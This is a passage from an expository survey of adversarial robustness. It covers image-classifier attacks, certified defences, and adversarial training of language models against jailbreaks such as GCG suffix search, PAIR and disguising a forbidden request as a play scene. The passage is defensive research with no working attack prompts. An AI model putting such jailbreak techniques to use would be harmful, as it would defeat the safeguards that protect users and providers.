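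Larger networks and training sets multiply the computation required. Their best model has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million synthetic samples, some of them repeats. By their formula, training it to sort tiny pictures into ten classes took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They estimate about $4\times10^{22}$, roughly 30 times as many, for the smallest version of Llama, Meta's 2023 general-purpose language model.

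Adversarial training methods that use less compute are less dependable at larger perturbation budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), free training had 40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smallest budget, 28% at the next, and 0% at the two largest.

Testing a model's robustness is also slow. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues report times of 114.6 and 177.0 hours for running AutoAttack on RobustBench's top two CIFAR-10 models, using one V100, an older data-centre GPU. A provider that frequently retrains its model has to spend time on both training and testing each time.

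Pan and colleagues propose a faster attack that lets the change temporarily exceed $\varepsilon$, then cuts it back. This helps the search escape from points where every small step within the limit would weaken the attack. The method found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, using 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. Many scores on the leaderboard are therefore still a little too high.

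### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation alone would close the remaining gap. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic pictures, and attacked each with 40-step PGD. They fitted the terms for model and dataset size to 40 runs with their best generator, then fitted the effect of picture quality to runs with three others. The formula also predicted the results for two generators that they had left out of the fit. For a perfect generator, it is

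$$\text{loss} = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The exponents are small, so progress is expensive. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures.

Even with unlimited weights and pictures, a loss of 0.48 remains. To turn losses into accuracies, the team fitted a straight line,

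$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\times\text{loss},$$

which gives a ceiling of 89.8%. With their best real generator the remaining loss is about 0.56, and the ceiling drops to about 84%. They estimate that getting to human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with perfect data. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 top-end GPUs.

The formula implied that the previous best model, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it saw. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger model.

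The ceiling is much less certain. No model in the study came close to 90%, and nobody has a perfect generator. Another formula the team fitted to the same experiments leaves a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% on the straight line. Both formulas describe only WideResNets trained with one recipe, and a better architecture or training method could have a different limit.

### People on the same pictures

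The team then checked whether people could do better. Their best model had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group labelled the attacked versions of these pictures, with no time limit, and rated their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

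On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, compared with 85.31% for GPT-4.

Some attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, such as dog for a picture labelled horse. A change within 8/255 can therefore change the correct class of pictures this small.

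Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and that of humans to 96.46%. The benchmark therefore makes models look somewhat worse than they are, but the model still trails humans by about 17 points.

The close match between the human score of 90% and the predicted ceiling of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because only three colleagues were tested and they also mislabelled some unaltered pictures. The attacks were aimed at one model, so attacks on a more robust model would produce different pictures and perhaps a different human score.

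### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Most inputs to a hosted model are not attacks, so its accuracy on clean inputs matters a lot. A photo site that classifies a million uploads a day makes 10,000 more mistakes daily for each percentage point of accuracy it loses.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which some loss is unavoidable. In a version with round numbers, each input belongs to class + or class −. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Each of 900 weak features averages 0.1 for class + and −0.1 for class −, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 900 points to the right class 99.9% of the time.

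An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can move all the weak features to the averages of the other class, so a model that relies on them is wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.2 can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but a model that uses only that feature can't exceed 95% accuracy.

A more sophisticated model can't avoid this, because an attacked + input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered − input with a wrong one. To score above 95% on unaltered inputs, a model has to classify some inputs of this kind as −, so it misclassifies the attacked + inputs that look the same. A model with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

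The example is more realistic than Zhang and colleagues' alternating labels, since photographs plausibly contain many faint cues. But it depends on an attacker being able to make one class indistinguishable from the other. If every picture of a cat is more than $2\varepsilon$ away from every picture of a dog, no picture is within $\varepsilon$ of both, and a perfect classifier could be both accurate and robust. Human performance on the valid CIFAR-10 pictures suggests that photographs of different classes are mostly this far apart.

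*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, a 2022 entry on RobustBench, attributes the conflict to how researchers define robustness. The invalid pictures partly support this reply, because the standard definition penalises a model for answering "dog" when a picture of a horse has been changed to look like a dog.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) locates part of the conflict in a network's last layer. This layer usually multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class, which makes it sensitive to small differences. Measuring the distance from the features to a typical example of each class is less sensitive, so it is harder to fool but worse at telling similar classes apart. Wang proposes combining the two methods, but the combination makes gradients unreliable and required a specially designed test, so the reported gains deserve some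 caution.

The RobustBench table seems to favour the optimists. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2017, and the leading model is only about one point less accurate on clean pictures than the standard model in the table. However, that standard model is an old and fairly small one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with better baselines. The figures are differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

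| Test | All robust models against the same or a similar architecture | All robust models against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | −7.6 | −12.0 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | −3.5 | −7.7 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | −17.5 | −29.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | −8.5 | −17.9 | −13.1 |

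ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Comparing each robust model with a baseline of the same architecture is the fairer way to isolate the effect of adversarial training, although Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half of the models. Only two robust models beat their matched baseline, each by 0.4 points.

Adversarial training with current methods lowers clean accuracy, and the loss can be large when there are many classes, but it may not be inevitable. More and better data has improved clean and robust accuracy at the same time, which wouldn't happen if the best models were already at a fixed limit. A provider can also run a robust and an ordinary classifier together. The best such combination on RobustBench, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean accuracy, 1.5 points higher than the leader, and 69.71% robust accuracy, 4 points lower.

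### Attacks outside the trained budget

Adversarial training covers only the changes that the trainer's attack can make. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 never changes any single value by more than that amount. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the other standard setting for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change one value by half of the full colour range, about 16 times as much. The attacker could instead change 16 values by an eighth of the range each, which is still about four times the $\ell_\infty$ budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten of RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ models under three distance measures and concludes that testing with only one hides some of the worst failures.

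A sticker or patch exceeds the budget by much more, because it replaces some pixels completely. Rotating a picture slightly also exceeds it, because moving a sharp edge between light and dark by one pixel changes some values by far more than 8/255. People can still recognize the picture after any of these changes. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only hue and saturation reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

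In their own experiment with people, they laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. Six people labelled 25 pictures at each level of opacity and were more than 93% accurate at every level, while several models became much less accurate even at the faintest. One of the networks they had retrained on such patterns did far better, which supports adversarial training as a remedy for an attack that the provider knows about. But the protection didn't extend to new colours, so a user of the photo site could get around it by choosing colours that weren't used in training.

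Croce and colleagues consider robustness to small $\ell_p$ changes necessary but not sufficient. They also cite research in which this robustness helped against other kinds of change, so training for one budget may give some protection outside it. A provider would have to measure that protection for each kind of change it cares about.

### Recovering faces from a robust model

Adversarial training may also make it easier to recover private training data. In a model inversion attack, someone with the weights of a face-recognition model searches for images that the model confidently identifies as a certain person. If the search succeeds, the resulting images look like that person.

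Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that several defences against this attack work by making models less robust. On one network, a defence cut the share of reconstructions that a separate model could identify from 88% to 19%. It also cut accuracy from 90% to zero under adversarial changes about 60 times smaller than 8/255. Across three such defences and the undefended models, accuracy under tiny adversarial changes almost perfectly predicted how well reconstruction worked.

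Torp and colleagues then reversed adversarial training, rewarding networks for following adversarial changes instead of ignoring them. Reconstruction success fell from 84% to 6.5%. They attribute the drop to these networks' reliance on cues that an attacker can easily flip but people can't see. Robust models have to use cues that people can see, while a face reconstructed from the invisible ones is unrecognizable.

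This is good evidence that making a model less robust can protect faces, but weaker evidence about the harm from ordinary adversarial training, because every privacy defence in the comparison already had zero accuracy at 8/255. Croce and colleagues measured privacy leakage in models from RobustBench and found that robust models didn't always leak more than standard ones. The attack also requires the model's weights, so a provider that keeps them secret is at less risk.

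### The gap in dimension

Why does the problem persist after a decade of work? Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that networks accept far too many pictures as members of each class. For a class $c$, they consider all possible pictures that the network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

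They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample from it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples in one of 3,072 perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 20.

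For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, $d$ is about 10. For an ordinary network it is about 3,060, almost the maximum, and the samples look like noise. The most robust networks have a $d$ of about 250. On ImageNet, $d$ is about 20 for photographs and over 130,000 for an ordinary network.

A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every picture, so a small change should be enough to enter it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among pictures with $D$ values. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

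$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is a kind of average radius. With $D = 3{,}072$ and radii chosen to match an ordinary network, this falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

The theory predicts that robust networks should have a lower $d$ and sets that lie further from random pictures. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and similar trends appeared on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, samples from the classes with the lowest $d$ began to look like dogs, deer and horses.

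These results show that robust networks accept a narrower range of pictures than other networks, but even the best accept a much wider range than people do. The title makes the stronger claim that robustness requires closing this gap, but the evidence for that is only a correlation. None of the networks had been trained specifically to lower $d$. Adversarial training could cause both the robustness and the lower $d$, without either causing the other.

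A network that is confidently right about a photograph and everything within $\varepsilon$ of it accepts a small box that extends in all 3,072 directions, so robustness can't require the accepted set to be 10-dimensional in the strict sense. But the set's spread in most directions could shrink, and $d$ measures that spread.

The measurements may exaggerate the relationship. The samples start as noise that varies in every direction, so if the search has to move them only a little, they will still vary in every direction at the end. Distance and $d$ are then partly measurements of the same thing. The fixed 90% confidence threshold is also a problem, because robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even about test pictures they classify correctly. Dividing a network's class scores by a constant would change which pictures pass the threshold, and perhaps $d$, without changing its robust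 accuracy.

The ellipsoid doesn't explain real attacks either. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves a picture by only about 1.7. The distances measured in ordinary networks are much shorter than the ellipsoid predicts, so something besides dimension must bring those sets so close. A more direct test would be to train a network to have a low $d$ without showing it any attacks, then run AutoAttack on it.

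## Training for robustness that can be proved

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an image of a handwritten eight. PGD ran for 200 steps with ten random restarts and found no change that made the network misclassify the image. An exhaustive search found a change within the same budget that made the network classify it as a two.

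### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate for an input $x$ is a radius $R$ for which someone has proved that

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le R.$$

The proof covers every input within the radius, so it holds however an attacker searches for an adversarial example. Certified accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that budget.

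A model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it, because checking a neural network exactly can take time that grows exponentially with its size. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network that kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They gave a verification program 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it couldn't prove the network robust on any of them. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 42%. To get useful certificates, researchers have to build or train the model so that its robustness is easy to prove.

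### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get certificates from any classifier that copes well with random noise:

1. Train the classifier on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every value, keeping the right labels.
2. To classify a new picture, make many noisy copies and let the classifier label each one.
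3. Return the most common label, or abstain if the vote is too close.
4. To certify the answer, estimate the probability $p$ that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and compute the radius from it.

With two classes, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. Take $\sigma = 0.5$, on a scale where 1 is the full colour range. If 90% of the copies agree, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. If 99% agree, it is about 1.16. With more classes, one can treat all the losing labels as a single rival and use the same formula.

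The formula works because altering the picture by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. For a small change the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't shift much. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Even for that classifier, the winning label keeps a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

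With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a change of length 0.3 leaves the leading class with at least 75% of the vote, and a change of length 0.64 can bring it down to a tie. The proof depends on the classifier only through $p$, so it applies to networks of any size. No larger radius can be proved without knowing more about the classifier.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p$, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The number of copies limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the largest possible radius is about 1.2 with 1,000 copies and 1.9 with 100,000.

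Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At that speed, a photo site with a million uploads a day would need about 1,300 graphics cards. But the site doesn't have to certify every upload, because the vote is equally robust whether or not the site computes the radius. It could certify a set of test pictures once and then classify each upload with 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per picture. However, the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, compared with 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie, so the site would need people to check those uploads.

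More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, $\sigma = 0.25$ gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

Later versions remove the noise before classifying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that ready-made diffusion models do this very well. However, they can misestimate the amount of noise, especially at larger radii, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that training the classifier for this problem raised certified accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

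*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. Such a calculation proves the real network's robustness only if the approximation error is also bounded.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, follows a whole box of possible inputs through the network instead of one input. Take the input (0.6, 0.4) and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The first value can then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the second from 0.3 to 0.5. Suppose a layer computes

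$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

At the centre of the box, $h_1$ is 1.0 and $h_2$ is 0.2. The uncertainty in each output is the sum of the input uncertainties, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For both outputs, this is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.4. The usual next step, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it leaves both ranges unchanged.

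Let the final score be $h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$, with "positive" as the answer when it is above zero. The score simplifies to $2x_2 - 0.5$, which never falls below 0.1, so the answer is safe. IBP can't certify this because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Those two values can't occur together, since the lowest $h_1$ requires $x_1 = 0.5$ and the highest $h_2$ requires $x_1 = 0.7$. This kind of error builds up from layer to layer, and in an ordinary deep network the final bounds are usually too wide to prove anything.

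Training can fix this by including the bounds in the loss. Suppose it halves the weight on $h_2$, so the score becomes $h_1 - 0.5h_2 - 0.5$. The lower bound from IBP rises to 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which certifies the answer. The true minimum is now 0.2, so the gap between it and the bound has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1.

For a real classifier, Gowal and colleagues take the lower bound of the right class's score and the upper bounds of all the others, and compute the usual loss on these pessimistic scores. They average this with the loss on the unaltered picture. They start training with a budget of zero and only the ordinary loss, then slowly increase the budget and the weight on the pessimistic loss. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two extra passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for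 seven-step adversarial training and 1.5 for ordinary training.

The bounds become tight. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, IBP alone proved robustness for 31.6% of the test images, and a far slower solver raised this only to 32.0%.

Oddly, training on more precise bounds tends to give worse results. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that such bounds make the loss harder to minimise. The best recent methods instead combine IBP with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues train a new network to give the same answers on attacked pictures as an adversarially trained network gives on the unaltered ones, and a second term in the loss keeps the IBP bounds tight.

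### Networks with limited sensitivity

A third approach limits how fast any of the network's outputs can change. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than $L$ times that distance. If the highest class score is $s_1$ and the next is $s_2$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

For scores of 2.0 and 1.5 with $L = 1$, the radius is about 0.35. Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network and involves no randomness.

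A large lead doesn't show that a network is robust if $L$ is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erased the lead. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

Designers usually keep $L$ at 1 by building every layer from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses rotations and sideways shifts of parts of the picture, which take little enough computation to use in networks with two billion weights. Training also has to widen the right class's lead over the others, because otherwise the certificates are valid but cover only tiny changes to the input.

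### Certified accuracy and its price

| Model and test | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Proof for one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | Solver |
| Melis and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | Solver |
| Hu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | One pass |
| Hu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | One pass |
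| Hu and colleagues, ImageNet | $\ell_2$ 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | One pass |
| Hu and colleagues, ImageNet | $\ell_2$ 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | One pass |

Training for provable robustness at 8/255 greatly reduces accuracy. The leading model on RobustBench has 40 points more clean accuracy than Melis and colleagues' certified network and about twice the robust accuracy. Part of this difference comes from network size and training data. But Melis and colleagues also adversarially trained a network with the same architecture as their certified one. It had 20 points more clean accuracy and did five points better under AutoAttack. The certified network's advantage is that its robust accuracy is known to lie between 35.8% and 36.7%.

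There has been little progress at this budget. A 2020 model on RobustBench already had 32.24% certified accuracy and 44.73% clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues list SortNet, a specialized Lipschitz design, at 40.4% certified and 54.8% clean accuracy, which is better than their own result.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned old and new IBP methods with equal effort, and plain IBP was still among the best at 8/255. They also found that researchers commonly choose their training settings using the test pictures. When they used separate pictures to choose the settings, the results were always worse. Each certificate is still valid, but published certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than a provider would get on new pictures.

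The solvers are also slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the models they selected from one method at 2/255, and 1,585 hours for those from another. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut these times to 208 and 227 hours and did not change how the methods compared.

Hu and colleagues' 81.7% is higher than any result at 8/255, but it is for a much smaller perturbation. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by only 0.65 of a step on the 0 to 255 colour scale.

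Smoothing still does better on ImageNet at a radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 model had 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at that radius, though they ran certification on only 500 photographs. Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. This seems a minor concern for a photo site, since both methods fail to correctly certify most photographs at that radius.

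### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Suppose someone alters a violent picture so that the model calls it harmless, then uploads it to the photo site. That answer may still have a certificate showing that no further small change to the picture would alter it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that a certificate doesn't reveal whether an input has already been attacked. They also warn that attackers who can see certificates learn where not to look for adversarial examples, so a provider should keep certificates private.

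This limits what a provider can learn from a certificate about a single upload, but certified accuracy is still useful. If the model labels an original picture correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, it also labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$ correctly. The provider knows roughly what share of pictures is protected this way, though not whether a particular upload is one of them.

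The guarantee also holds only for the chosen measure of distance. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 70.6% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255. The model's accuracy was 21.0% under attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

Mistakes in the software can invalidate a certificate even within its radius. Brau and colleagues describe a flaw in a well-known program for certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test pictures, but more than 1.58% of the test pictures had adversarial examples within the stated radius, so some of the certificates were false. A common source of such errors is a method that approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. Stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large.

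Robustness is harder to prove for text because no simple measure of distance matches meaning. A paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies text classifiers against a limited number of edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one piece of text. But a single edit can reverse the meaning, as when "this drug is now legal" becomes "this drug is not legal", so a model that gives both sentences the same answer may be wrong about one of them.

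The networks behind language models are also difficult to certify. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so no fixed $L$ limits how fast the output can change. Researchers have built modified attention layers that do have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Even a good certificate against a few edits would do little against jailbreaks, because someone who rewrites a forbidden request as a scene in a play may add hundreds of words.

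## Adversarial training of language models and agents

Developers lack useful robustness certificates for language models, so they train the models on attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did with image classifiers. Their method changes an image's pixel values along the gradient of the loss, keeps the change within a limit ε, and trains the classifier on the altered image with its original label. Each step needs a substitute when the input is text.

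### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced with a different token. The gradient can suggest replacements, but it poorly predicts the effect of a change as large as swapping a whole token, so the attacker has to try many candidates. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes to append to a request.

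This makes attacks slow. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested defences with GCG, which uses gradients to search for such suffixes. The search took so long that they halved the number of test requests for their largest model. Adversarial training is even slower, because old attacks stop working as the weights change and the trainer has to keep searching for new ones.

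A picture of a dog has one correct label, but a request for help with a crime has countless acceptable responses and countless harmful ones. Trainers pick an example of each, and testers usually have another language model judge the responses. There is also no agreed limit ε on how much an attacker may change a request, so trainers can't simply protect a small region around each one.

### Continuous adversarial training

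A way around the slow search is to attack the numbers that the model computes from the text. The first step inside a language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Embeddings can change gradually, so PGD works on them. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the objective of this continuous adversarial training as

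$$\min_\theta\left\{-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]\right\}.$$

In the first term, $x$ is a harmful request, $E(x)$ its embeddings, $y$ a harmful answer and $\tilde y$ a safe one. The attack $\delta^*$ can shift each token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$, and PGD searches for the shift that makes the harmful answer most likely. If the harmful answer is then three times as likely as the safe one, the logarithm of the safe-to-harmful probability ratio is −1.1 and the loss is high. Training lowers the loss by raising this ratio.

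The second term, the utility loss, uses ordinary requests $u$ with good answers $v$ and no attack. Without it, a model could do perfectly by refusing everything. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the safety term counts. The ratio in the safety term can grow without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so trainers stop rewarding improvement past a threshold. Otherwise the model would keep losing ordinary ability with no useful gain in safety.

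The method takes little compute. Fu and Wang trained six models with 2 to 8 billion weights in 6 to 17 minutes each, adjusting only small matrices added to the models.

### Why invented embeddings help against real text

The altered embeddings don't correspond to any words, so users can't send them. It isn't obvious that training on them should help against text that users can type.

Fu and Wang offer the first theoretical explanation, for a model simple enough to analyse. It is a transformer with linear attention, and its "prompt" is a list of $N$ solved examples, each a point with a number that depends linearly on it. The model has to infer the rule and predict the number for a new point. The attacker alters the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, much as a jailbreaker appends a suffix. The trainer alters the embeddings of all the examples by up to $\varepsilon$ each. Fu and Wang prove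 that the trained model's error under attack is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+\text{a constant},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The training radius $\varepsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius lowers the limit on the error. Robustness to changed embeddings therefore carries over to changed inputs, at least in this model.

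The result explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The experiments on real models used $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and $0.05^4$ is about 0.000006. If the smallest singular value were 1, a number this small would hardly change the fraction, though the formula leaves out constants that could matter. The formula also gives only an upper limit, and a different training radius may change the singular values.

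The formula favours singular values that are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of these values and retrained the six models. On Vicuna-7B this raised the utility score from 37% to 65%, but it also raised GCG's success rate from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-2-7B it cut GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss of utility. However, the new method also used a lower weight on safety ($\alpha$ = 0.1 instead of 0.5), which could by itself explain the Vicuna result. Varying the weight of the penalty fivefold made no consistent difference. The experiments therefore give the theory little support.

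### Measured robustness and utility

These are Fu and Wang's results before and after ordinary continuous training. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Utility is the length-adjusted share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
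| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

The training makes these attacks less successful but damages the models. Mistral-7B went from beating the older model nine times out of ten to losing to it five times out of six, a decline so large that few providers would release the resulting model.

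Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that adversarial training does to a model's ability to write answers. Coalson and Hong tested continuous adversarial training on five models. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 63.4% to 62.7%, but scores for multi-turn conversation fell from 6.6 to 5.6 out of 10.

The two groups also got opposite results on robustness. In Coalson and Hong's tests, continuous training raised PAIR's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 11% to 31%, whereas Fu and Wang measured a fall from 24.2% to 13.4%. They used different training settings, test requests and versions of the attack, so one group's figures are a poor guide to how another version of the defence will perform.

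### Changing the model's internal states

A language model has dozens of layers between its input and output, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Continuous training alters only the vectors that enter the first layer, while latent adversarial training alters the activations in later layers. The attack changes these activations in whatever way makes a harmful answer most likely, and the trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway.

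In latent adversarial training, the attack alters the model's internal states directly, without having to find text that would produce the same change. The training can therefore prepare a model for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they disturb the same states. Some of the training may also be wasted on states that no text can produce.

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, target a model's harmful internal states. Coalson and Hong describe the training as steering these states towards nonsensical output so that the model can't use them. The other two methods teach the model to refuse under attack. With circuit breakers, an attacker who gets past the refusal should receive gibberish instead of instructions.

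### Over-refusal and fail-closed training

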